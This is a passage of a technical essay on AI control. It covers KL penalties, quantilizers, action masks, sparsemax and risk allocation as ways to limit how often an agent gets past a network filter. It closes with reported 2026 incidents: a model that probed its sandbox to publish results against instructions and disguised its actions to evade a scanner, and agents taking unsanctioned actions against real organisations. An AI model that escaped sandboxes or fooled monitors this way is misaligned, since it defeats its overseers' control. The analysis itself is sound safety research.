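The base probability in the table is for the whole episode, so even a fixed total KL budget is looser in longer episodes. If the base policy relays once in a million steps, its chance of relaying at least once is about 0.1% over 1,000 steps and 1% over 10,000. Making at least one relay certain takes 13.8 nats in a single step, 6.9 nats over 1,000 steps and 4.6 nats over 10,000.

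Training that stops short of the optimal tilted policy protects the company only if it leaves the agent noticeably worse at pursuing its reward. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* shows that a policy's regularized score falls short of the best possible by T times the policy's total divergence from the optimal policy. In the example with 2,000 remaining steps, the optimal policy relays 99.8% of the time. An agent whose score is within T of the optimum is within 1 nat of that policy, so by the same inequality as before, it complies at most about 25% of the time.

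### Imitators that cannot rule things out

These guarantees concern the distance from the base policy, but the company trusts the programmers whom that policy imitates. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell examine the gap between the two in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They first observe that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as distances do. Suppose that the programmers never relay, and that a model imitating them relays once in a million steps because it can't be sure they never would. The programmers' divergence from the imitator is then very small. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the programmers.

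Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that reasons by *Solomonoff induction*. It gives every computer program that might be producing the humans' actions a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more. According to the theorem, once something happens for the first time, such as the server returning an error code that nobody has seen before, some policy can get arbitrarily close to the highest achievable utility while its divergence from the imitator over the entire remaining horizon stays below a bound. In bits, this bound is the combined length of the shortest programs that compute the utility function, the event and one technical quantity from the proof, plus a small constant.

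The proof pairs each program with a double that behaves identically until the new event happens, then searches for a policy with high utility and follows it. Specifying the event, the utility function and the search takes only Δ extra bits, so the double's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Both programs make the same predictions before the event, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. When the event happens, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief is therefore on programs that will pursue high utility. A policy that makes this behaviour certain can have a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

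More training data doesn't by itself reduce the KL divergence this requires, because the bound doesn't depend on how much data the imitator was trained on. More data only makes unprecedented events harder to describe, and the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. By the chain rule, the agent also uses none of its KL budget while it copies the imitator, so it can wait and save the whole budget for the first event that suits it.

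The required KL divergence Δ could still be large. If the extra instructions took 100 bytes, that would be 800 bits, or about 555 nats, and an episode limit of 10 or 20 nats would block this manoeuvre. The theorem is worrying for long-running agents because Δ doesn't grow with the number of steps remaining after the event. An allowance of 0.01 nats per step reaches 555 nats after about 55,000 steps.

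### The silent teacher

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so in 2024 the four researchers looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Its base version, which is trained only to predict text, played a student in a written conversation and served as the base policy for an agent playing the teacher. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

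The researchers first tried the usual method, a constant penalty per nat of KL divergence. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept it from learning anything. They therefore built a network that can't exceed a fixed KL budget for the episode and that sets how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

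The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tend to produce empty replies from the student, which count as neutral and score 0.5. With a KL limit of 20 nats, an agent could establish mutual silence, and it also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty exchanges fitted into the episode. With 10 nats it couldn't guarantee silence or change the spacing, but it still used nearly all of its KL allowance to move toward silence and partly succeeded. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages. After several empty exchanges, the base model itself predicts more of them, so continuing adds little.

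Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations the training data was drawn from has a teacher who repeatedly answers a shy student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the argument about imitators predicts.

They then retrained the agents on chats of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the chat came after the switch. The researchers advise developers to count total KL divergence instead of divergence per token. Spread over 256 tokens, 20 nats is less than 0.08 per token, and developers could not tell from that average what the agent did.

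GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82.3% of pairs. It also judged the less optimized teacher more complex or unpredictable in 71% to 96% of pairs, depending on which two teachers it compared.

The teacher faced no safeguard, and the harm was a rude chat, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often an agent would attack a network filter. It does show a KL budget going almost entirely into one switch of behaviour that required little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves one part of their theory untested. In the theorem, near-optimal behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. They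 also say that the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure, and that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, though they regard it as a stand-in for ever more careful prediction.

### Asking for help instead of guessing

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under a total variation limit makes an action more likely than it is under the base policy only if the action is optimal for the agent's own utility function. This holds even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted humans.

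Their own proposal keeps KL divergence and changes the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of its most credible models of the humans' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three credible models of a programmer put the chance of debugging at 90%, 97% and 99.9%, and the chance of relaying at zero, one in a million and one in a thousand. The imitator debugs with probability 90% and relays with probability zero. With the remaining 10% probability, it asks a human what to do.

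If the true description of the humans is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the humans, so an upper limit on the first also applies to the second. In the paper's phrase, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" becomes "Don't do anything I mightn't do". With suitable settings, the true description stays in the set with high probability, provided it was among the initial candidates.

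The need for help declines over time, because the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum. This guarantee is loose for a busy company, since a probability proportional to the step number to the power −0.4 satisfies it and still leads to about 420 requests in the first 10,000 steps. The guarantee also depends on how well the humans behave, and they sometimes get around network filters themselves.

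More fundamentally, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour limits what a superhuman system could do.

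Readers on LessWrong debated this last point in a thread about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One wrote that the plan works until somebody wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that reward has the same limitation, because a reward learned from familiar cases may also fail in unfamiliar ones. A further reply held that reward generalizes better, since people can recognize a cure for malaria even if it was reached by steps they would never have taken. That seems right for new medicines, but it matters less for the repair agent, which does work that programmers do every day.

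The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in July 2025, and one of its researchers has since tried another approach. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) change what the agent believes about rewards instead of using a base policy. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive a very large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose and becomes wary of novel schemes. If L is 10,000 and the agent assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a single such loss, the expected loss of 10 cancels a gain of 10. If the gain grows with the horizon, either L or the probability the agent assigns to the loss has to grow too.

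### Errors with heavy tails

In the cases so far, a KL budget has at least limited how often a rare event can happen, but it may not limit how much the agent thinks it gains. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows this for rewards with a *heavy tail*, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

If the base policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, rewards above 1,000 have a base probability of one in a billion. Raising this to one in a thousand adds at least about 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million also adds about 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. The agent can thus get the same gain with less and less KL divergence by going further into the tail, and the paper proves that an arbitrarily high average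 reward is compatible with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. With an exponential tail, where the base chance is exp(−t), both changes would require about 1 nat.

If the extreme rewards are errors in the agent's scoring, the resulting policy can look superb by the agent's estimate and be no more useful than the base policy. Estimates that multiply many uncertain factors, one for each stage of a long plan, are one source of heavy tails, because they tend toward a lognormal distribution. A single mistake in such an estimate could make a plan to relay look enormously valuable.

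Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they examined. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two models and 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them, and the results mostly looked light-tailed. An automated search did find high-scoring sequences, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty leads to better and better outcomes. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and they conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked.

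Capping the reward prevents this failure, but the agent then ignores real differences beyond the cap, which would be serious for an agent that trades stocks. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the divergence instead. Rényi divergences of order above 1 give more weight than KL does to large probability ratios between the two policies. In the example above, the order-2 divergence is 6.9 nats for the first move and 13.8 for the second, so it grows as the policy moves further into the tail. The paper proves that a fixed limit on such a divergence prevents unlimited inflation of the reward for a broad class of tails, including many heavier than exponential. At infinite order, the limit becomes a cap on the largest ratio, which is also how a quantilizer limits its departures from its base distribution.

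### KL penalties in training since 2024

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized to a predictive base policy. This soon stopped being true of openly documented reasoning models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists six projects that trained without the KL penalty or advised against it, and two that kept it and also reported good results. *DAPO*, one of the six, drops the penalty on the ground that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. Another, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty held the model so close to its starting point that its mathematics scores stopped improving.

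Without the penalty, the optimal policy simply maximizes reward, and the base policy protects against circumvention only by making the model unlikely to try it during training. A model that relays once in a million episodes has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 training episodes. If it does, and the relay earns more reward, training can reinforce it.

When training keeps the KL penalty, the coefficient may be tiny. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. If that coefficient is the temperature, a reward gain of 0.0014 would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about even odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the base model once the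 coefficient is small enough. A penalty can therefore keep training stable while doing almost nothing to limit circumvention.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the base policy with a recent copy of the model in training, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and learning slows. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, the next round tilts an already tilted policy, and the exponents add. In the example with 1,000 remaining steps, the probability of relaying starts at one in a million, rises to 2.2% after the first round, and reaches 99.8% after one replacement and a second round, although the agent is never more than 4 nats from its current base policy.

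## Limits that hold for a whole episode

A KL budget limits an average, whereas a *quantilizer*, which samples from the best-scoring fraction q of its base policy's choices, makes no event more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. Suppose the base policy relays in one job in a million. A KL budget of 4.6 nats for the whole job would let the agent relay in up to 38% of jobs. A quantilizer that samples from the best 1% of the base policy's jobs also stays within 4.6 nats, but it relays in at most one job in 10,000.

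### The 1/q limit and its price

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, the base policy could be modelled on human behaviour, giving more probability to the actions that people would more often take.

A quantilizer ranks everything the base policy might do from highest to lowest utility, then keeps options from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last option would push the total past q, it keeps only the part of that option's probability that fits. It drops the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to one. When q is 1, the agent imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it takes the best action that the base policy ever takes.

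Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the central property for single actions, and the proof extends to any event E. The base policy gives E a probability of π₀(E). At most all of that probability survives the cut, and the quantilizer then divides it by q, so

quantilizer's probability of E ≤ π₀(E)/q

The proof doesn't use the utilities or require anyone to name E in advance, so it covers ways of getting past the filter that no one at the company has thought of. It also limits expected costs. MIRI reports that a quantilizer with q at 10% has an expected cost at most ten times that of its base policy, whatever the costs are.

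The same limit applies to good outcomes, so a quantilizer can do reliably only what the base policy already does fairly often. If the base policy fixes a bug in 5% of runs and those runs score highest, a quantilizer with q at 10% fixes it half the time, and one with q at 5% always does. But if the base policy fixes the bug once in 100,000 runs, a quantilizer with q at 1% fixes it at most once in 1,000.

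Long jobs also leave less room for selection. A base policy that relays once in a million steps relays in about 0.1% of 1,000-step jobs. To keep the agent's total probability below 1%, the company can set q no lower than about 10%. In 10,000-step jobs, the base policy's total is already about 1%, so the company can't allow any selection.

A company could get a similar limit by running the base policy ten times and keeping the best run. The kept run can contain an outcome only if the outcome occurs in at least one of the ten, so its probability is at most ten times the base probability. If the runs use the real package server, the company also has to worry about the nine runs it discards, but the probability that the policy relays in at least one of the ten runs is also at most ten times the base probability.

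One proposed variant loses the guarantee. It takes everything that scores within 10% of the maximum, rather than the best 10% of the base policy's choices. If relaying scores 1.0 and the best honest run scores 0.85, only the relaying runs are within range, so the agent relays every time, no matter how rarely the base policy does.

### Selecting at each step or over the whole episode

Suppose a route past the filter takes four choices. The agent picks an unusual package, opens the package server's settings page to find it, starts a terminal there, and then relays its traffic through that terminal. The first three choices only put the agent in a position to relay. If the base policy makes each choice 1% of the time once it has made the previous ones, it completes the route once in 100 million jobs.

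A quantilizer with q at 1% that ranks whole jobs completes the route at most once in a million jobs. But if the agent quantilizes each step separately with the same q, the steering choice may make up the entire top 1% at each of the first three steps, and relaying may make up the entire top 1% at the fourth. If so, the agent completes the route every time, because the base policy makes each of these choices fairly often, even though it extremely rarely makes all four in one job.

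The comparison is unfair to step-by-step selection because that agent selects much more strongly than the whole-job agent. Taking the top 1% four times in a row can amount to taking the top 1 in 100 million once. To match an agent that takes the top 1% of whole jobs, the step-by-step agent would have to keep about the top 32% at each of the four steps.

| How the agent selects | Largest total selection over four steps | Largest chance of completing the route |
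|---|---|---|
| No selection | None | 1 in 100 million |
| Top 1% of whole jobs | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Top 32% at each step | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Top 1% at each step | 1 in 100 million | 100% |

Over 1,000 steps, the matching rule would discard only the worst 0.46% of choices at each step. Whole-job selection is more flexible because, if a single decision determines whether the repair succeeds, the agent can select the top 1% there and copy the base policy everywhere else.

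However, limiting selection at each step is sometimes better than limiting total selection. Suppose a repair has 20 parts and the base policy gets each one right half the time, so it completes the whole repair about once in a million jobs. Selecting the top 1% of whole jobs raises this to only about one in 10,000. An agent that takes the better half of its choices at each part always succeeds, if the scoring can tell right from wrong. The same agent's chance of completing the four-choice route rises at most 16-fold, to about one in 6 million, which is below the limit under whole-job selection. Light selection at each step therefore works well against short routes made of rare choices, but it fails against long routes made of common ones. A route of 20 choices, each of which the base policy makes half the time, could become certain just as the repair does.

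The agent can't control how the server responds, so if it ranked complete records of past jobs, it would partly be selecting for luck. For tasks with many steps, Carey proposes treating each complete policy as one action. One could, for example, fix in advance the random numbers that the base policy uses, so that each set of numbers determines what the agent would do in every situation it might meet. The agent ranks the sets by expected utility and follows one chosen at random from the top fraction q. Under each set, an event has some probability that depends on the server, and averaging over the sets gives the same 1/q limit.

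The limit applies to a single selection. An agent that chooses a plan from the top 1%, then stops twice during the job to choose a new one the same way, has made three selections. Each can make a given route up to 100 times as likely, so together they can make it up to a million times as likely.

### Jobs that do not affect one another

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent repairs 1,000 unrelated programs, and the base policy's scores on them are independent and normally distributed. Selecting the top 1% of whole sequences raises the average score by only 0.084 standard deviations per program, because good and bad results within a sequence mostly cancel. Selecting the top 1% separately for each program raises it by 2.67 standard deviations.

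Taylor therefore treated independent games separately, assuming that utilities and costs add up across them. The agent can then quantilize each game on its own, and its expected total cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy relays in one repair in a million, the agent relays in at most one in 10,000. The agent's probability of relaying at least once over the 1,000 repairs is then at most about 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for the base policy.

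The combined effect of selection becomes enormous over 1,000 repairs, but at most one round of selection raises the chance of any single harm. In the four-choice route, by contrast, every selection helped cause the same event. Real repairs may be less independent than they look. A connection the agent opens during one job may still be open during the next, and a script it saves in the first week may be what it needs in the second.

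Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea in 2018 to settings where one step does affect the next. Her setting is the *Markov decision process*, a model in which the agent's action and the current state of the world determine the probabilities of the next state. Instead of comparing actions, she compares how much time the agent and the base policy spend in each state. Write Z(s) for the agent's share of time in state s, and Z₀(s) for the base policy's. A *quantilal* policy maximizes

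expected reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states)

where η sets how much the agent must gain to justify a larger ratio. If the designer weights later steps less, the shares of time use the same weights. The penalty protects against the worst case among hidden costs that attach to states. An adversary who could put the whole cost on one state would choose the one with the largest ratio.

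This deals with steering, because a state reached through three unusual choices counts as one that the base policy rarely visits. It also recovers Taylor's result for independent games. Kosoy shows that the best policy needs only the current state and the step number as inputs, and that with ordinary discounting it can be computed in time polynomial in the number of states. The repair agent's state includes the contents of every file it can edit, so there are too many states to compute the policy exactly.

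A limit on the time an agent spends in a state can also be a weak limit on whether it ever enters that state. Suppose the base policy relays in one job in 100,000 and then keeps the connection open for 1,000 of the job's 10,000 steps. It spends one step in a million with the connection open. With a ratio of 100, the agent may spend one step in 10,000 with it open, so it can open a connection for a single step in every job. The designer could prevent this by including in the state a permanent record of whether the agent has ever opened a connection, and giving all the weight to the last step. The ratio would then limit the total probability that the agent ever opens one, but the reward would also have to depend only on how the job ends.

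### When quantilizing is worth it

The 1/q limit on the probability of relaying holds whatever else is true of the job. Carey works out when quantilizing also gives good results overall. He splits true performance into the utility that the agent sees and a part that it doesn't. The base policy comes from human demonstrations, and he assumes that the unseen part lowers the humans' true performance by at most k on average.

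If the hidden part can do harm but never good, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected utility minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. Suppose that programmers lose 0.02 per job from things the score leaves out, so k is 0.02. Imitating them loses no more than that, whereas a quantilizer with q at 10% might lose 0.2. The quantilizer's guarantee is better than the imitator's only if selection raises the score by more than 0.18, or by more than 1.98 with q at 1%.

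Hidden benefits can undo this. Suppose programmers relay in 1% of jobs, causing an unseen loss of 1,000 each time, and in another 1% they notice a security hole, producing an unseen gain of 1,000. On average they lose nothing, so k is zero. If the jobs with relaying happen to score best, a quantilizer with q at 1% relays every time and loses 1,000 per job. Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. When the losses have a limit but the benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating, so quantilizing is never better than both.

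Carey also tested quantilizers on three video games with altered rewards. In pinball, for example, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. He counted this as a fault in the true reward but not in the reward the agents saw. In all three games, an agent trained to maximize the visible reward exploited it and did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better.

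Imitation was harder to beat. In a game where a one-legged robot hops forward, the quantilizer with q at 1% did substantially better than the imitator. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in a game about driving a car up a hill and in pinball, the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. So the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong if imitation counts as a baseline.

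The amount of data may have contributed. The pinball recordings covered 380 games, so the top 1% is fewer than four games. Carey notes that his quantilizers saw only samples from the base distribution and learned an approximation of the selected part. The guarantee doesn't cover errors from the sampling or the approximation. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

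### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with little output?

According to a 2021 argument on LessWrong, quantilizers add nothing new. The argument rests on a comparison between a quantilizer that takes the top 1 in 2ⁿ of random strategies and a perfect maximizer that can output only n bits. A strategy that takes n bits to specify makes up roughly one in 2ⁿ of all random strategies, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the best of these, give or take a few bits. Conversely, the maximizer could use a fixed list of pseudo-random strategies. A list of a few times 2ⁿ entries will almost certainly include one from the top 1 in 2ⁿ, and specifying its position takes about n bits. The two agents therefore perform about equally well. The argument's conclusion is that quantilizers fail too, since safety researchers had already found restricting an AI's output an unsatisfactory way to control it.

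The replies focused on the base policy. Nearly all random motor commands make a robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q to be useful. If the base policy imitates people, q can be far larger. One commenter imagined people using a joystick to make a robot prepare coffee, and succeeding about half the time. A quantilizer with q at 25% would do better than those people. It would be equivalent to an imitator of humans plus a superintelligence that outputs only two bits, used as the human's random seed.

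This makes the equivalence reassuring. Two bits can choose among four human attempts at making coffee, and even a q of 1% corresponds to only 6.6 bits. A short message is dangerous when it can specify any program to run, which the original argument allowed by including strategies that type a program into another computer.

The same commenter noticed that the two descriptions suggest different inner workings. A maximizer confined to two bits might look for another way to affect the world, such as "rowhammer", an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. The 1/q limit applies to the quantilizer's official choice, but not to side effects of the computation that produces it.

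A related worry is that an agent that aims only for a good enough result may build a maximizer to get it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing the job to a maximizer would be bizarre under its base policy. That was a safer assumption about human programmers in 2015. If the base policy imitates programmers who routinely pass difficult bugs to other AI agents, the repair agent will do so too, and those agents may have no such limit.

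### Exact zeros

All of these limits multiply a base probability, so they are useful only when that probability is small. A chance of exactly zero at every step would be better, because the total would then be zero for any number of steps.

The most direct way to get a limit that holds for a whole episode is an *action mask*, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the repair agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of getting past the filter, spread evenly over 100 routes, and the company recognizes and masks 99 of them. If the agent goes back to debugging whenever it would have used a masked route, its chance per step falls to 1 in a million, and its total chance over 10,000 steps falls from 63% to 1%. If it tries the remaining route instead, the total stays at 63%.

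Broader masks block more routes but also forbid useful work. The company could rule out relaying through the package server by masking every command that contacts it, but then the agent could not install packages. A narrower mask that matches the text of the relay command would miss a script that does the same thing under another name.

Language models often use a different kind of cut-off. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most probable tokens at each point. *Nucleus sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed to remove the tail of improbable tokens that made GPT-2's text incoherent, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 95%. Both methods set the probability of every other token to exactly zero, but they remove tokens for being improbable, whether or not they are harmful. They may therefore block a clever honest fix that begins with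 an improbable token and still allow a common way around the filter.

Nucleus sampling removes none of the tokens in the rare 20-token command from earlier, where each token has a probability of one half, and it may make the command more likely. At a level of 95%, rescaling can divide each token's probability by as little as 0.95, which over 20 tokens makes the command up to 2.8 times as likely.

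*Sparsemax* produces zeros from the utilities instead. Softmax adds T times the entropy to expected utility, and sparsemax adds T/2 times one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, a quantity known as the Tsallis entropy of order 2. Setting the derivative to zero as before gives

π(a) = max(0, (U(a) − c)/T)

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add to one. Utility now enters in a straight line instead of through an exponential, and any action with a utility of c or less gets a probability of exactly zero.

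Sparsemax removes the problem of many bad options. With 100 equally good permitted actions, it gives zero probability to every action that is worse by at least a hundredth of the temperature, however many such actions there are. In the earlier case of 10,000 circumventing actions that each lose 5, softmax at T = 1 circumvents the filter 40% of the time, while sparsemax never does.

Sparsemax also has a tighter limit on lost utility than softmax. Each policy's regularized score is at least as high as that of always taking the best action, which has zero entropy of either kind. Each policy's utility can therefore fall short of the best by at most T times the largest possible value of its regularizer. With n actions, this limit is T ln n for softmax and (T/2)(1 − 1/n) for sparsemax. With 10,100 actions and T = 1, softmax could lose up to 9.2 per step, whereas sparsemax always loses less than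 0.5.

However, sparsemax protects less well than softmax when circumvention brings a gain. With 100 permitted actions and one circumventing action that gains 0.1, sparsemax at T = 1 circumvents the filter 10.9% of the time, about ten times as often as softmax. If the gain equals the temperature, sparsemax always circumvents the filter and gives the permitted actions zero probability, while softmax circumvents it only 2.6% of the time.

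Ideally, a policy would give circumvention zero probability without anyone having to recognize it first. Cutting off the upper end of the distribution could sometimes do this, and Alex Altair asked on LessWrong in 2023 why quantilizers don't. An agent could skip the best 0.1% of the base policy's jobs and sample from the next 1%. If relaying always gives the highest scores and the base policy relays in fewer than 0.1% of jobs, the agent never relays, and the 1/q limit still holds for everything else. However, the cut also removes the best honest repairs, and it misses any route that raises the score only slightly, because jobs with relaying then score about the same as good ordinary ones.

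A method therefore needs some way to distinguish circumventing actions from others before it can give them zero probability. A mask relies on someone having recognized the action. The other methods use rarity or score instead, so a circumventing action that is neither unusual nor badly scored keeps its probability.

### Sharing out a risk allowance

If some risk has to remain, the company can decide at which steps the agent may take it. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that something goes wrong at any point in the episode, for example to 1%. *Risk allocation* divides that 1% among the steps, not necessarily equally. If each step stays within its share, the total probability is at most 1% by the union bound.

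Suppose a repair job has 1,000 steps, and the company turns the network off for the 950 that don't need it. At 40 of the others, the agent downloads a package. Giving it direct access to the server saves 2 minutes each time, with a 0.01% chance that it uses the access to get past the filter. At the remaining 10, it changes the server's configuration. Direct access there saves 15 minutes each time, with a 0.1% chance of circumvention. If the agent has no direct access at one of these 50 steps, an employee carries out the step, which adds no risk.

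| How the company divides the 1% | Downloads with direct access | Configuration steps with direct access | Time saved | Total risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over all 1,000 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 minutes | 0% |
| Equally over the 50 network steps | 40 | 0 | 80 minutes | 0.4% |
| Configuration steps first | 0 | 10 | 150 minutes | 1% |
| Most time saved per unit of risk first | 40 | 6 | 170 minutes | 1% |

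Splitting the 1% risk allowance equally gives each of the 1,000 steps 0.001%, which is too little to allow direct access at any step. The best plan allows direct access for the downloads first, because they save 2 minutes for each 0.01% of risk, while the configuration steps save 1.5 minutes. The downloads use 0.4 percentage points of the allowance, and the remaining 0.6 cover six of the configuration steps.

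The agent may revise the plan as it works. If it needs only 30 downloads, it can use the spare 0.1% for a seventh configuration step. But risk it has already taken still counts against the limit, even if nothing went wrong. An agent that restored its full 1% allowance after every stretch without incident would reach a total risk of 9.6% after ten stretches.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each run or to the average over runs. A company that cares only about the average could allow a 20% risk in the 5% of jobs where the agent gets stuck and none in the others, which also averages 1%. This puts all the risk in the jobs where the agent has most reason to look for a way out, though it might be the most efficient use of the allowance. Requiring the shares to add up to at most 1% within every run rules this out but leaves some of the stuck jobs unfinished.

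The calculation requires knowing the risk at each step, and a quantilizer can put an upper limit on it. If the base policy would circumvent the filter at a configuration step 0.001% of the time, an agent that quantilizes that step with q at 1% does so at most 0.1% of the time, as in the table. But if the agent has steered itself into a situation where the base policy would do so 1% of the time, the upper limit at the same q is 100%. The agent therefore needs a reliable estimate of the base policy's rate in each situation, and has to set q to at least that rate divided by the step's share of the allowance. If the share is 0.1% and the base rate is 0.05%, q must be at least one half. At that share, a base rate above 0.1% makes even plain imitation too risky, and the agent has to leave the step to a person.

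## What long-running AI agents have done, and what tests can show

To divide a risk allowance among situations, a company has to know how often its agent gets around restrictions in each one. Reports from 2026 on long-running agents give some idea of this. If circumventions are independent slips, they should be scattered across many runs, with few in each, and an agent that fails to get past a filter should usually go back to its work. If they come from sustained search, most runs should contain no attempts and a few should contain many.

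Published incidents are a biased sample. People notice an agent that spends a whole day trying to get around a safeguard, but they might never report a single stray command. Studies that examine every run, including the uneventful ones, are better evidence.

### An agent that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which an agent runs. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

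In one case the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox, then published its result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, so a single success made the disclosure permanent.

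The difference between the old and new models seems to be what they did after a failure. Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox has an independent 2% chance of working. An agent that gives up after one attempt escapes 2% of the time, while one that makes up to 60 attempts escapes about 70% of the time. Both may be equally likely to make a first attempt, so a developer who measured only how often agents start trying would see no difference.

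In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were not public, and it tried to obtain them. A scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised what the scanner was looking for. It wrote, both to the user and in its own reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner, which makes it hard to call the evasion accidental. The case also shows why OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough, since each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The four-choice route past the filter also relied on steps being checked individually.

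OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. Its models had been getting worse at this as runs went on. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the agent was doing and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

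An agent that keeps trying gives such a monitor more chances to catch it. If the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each failed try in the example above, and pauses the agent for good when it does, the agent with 60 tries gets out about 17% of the time instead of 70%. If the agent's first try works, there are no failures to catch. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't learn from its failures what the monitor overlooks, but the model in OpenAI's account did learn this about the scanner.

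To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out, so its low rating seems partly due to luck.

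### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* is more useful than most accounts of this kind because it covers a complete set of runs. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a difficult hacking challenge on simulated networks, with access to the real internet so they could download tools. It had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations outside the simulation, in 10 of the 122 runs.

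If the 19 actions had been independent slips at one common rate, they would have fallen in about 18 different runs. They fell in only 10, which suggests clustering. But the runs used different models, and a few models with high rates could produce some of the clustering by themselves.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Runs expected if that model's actions fell independently |
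|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
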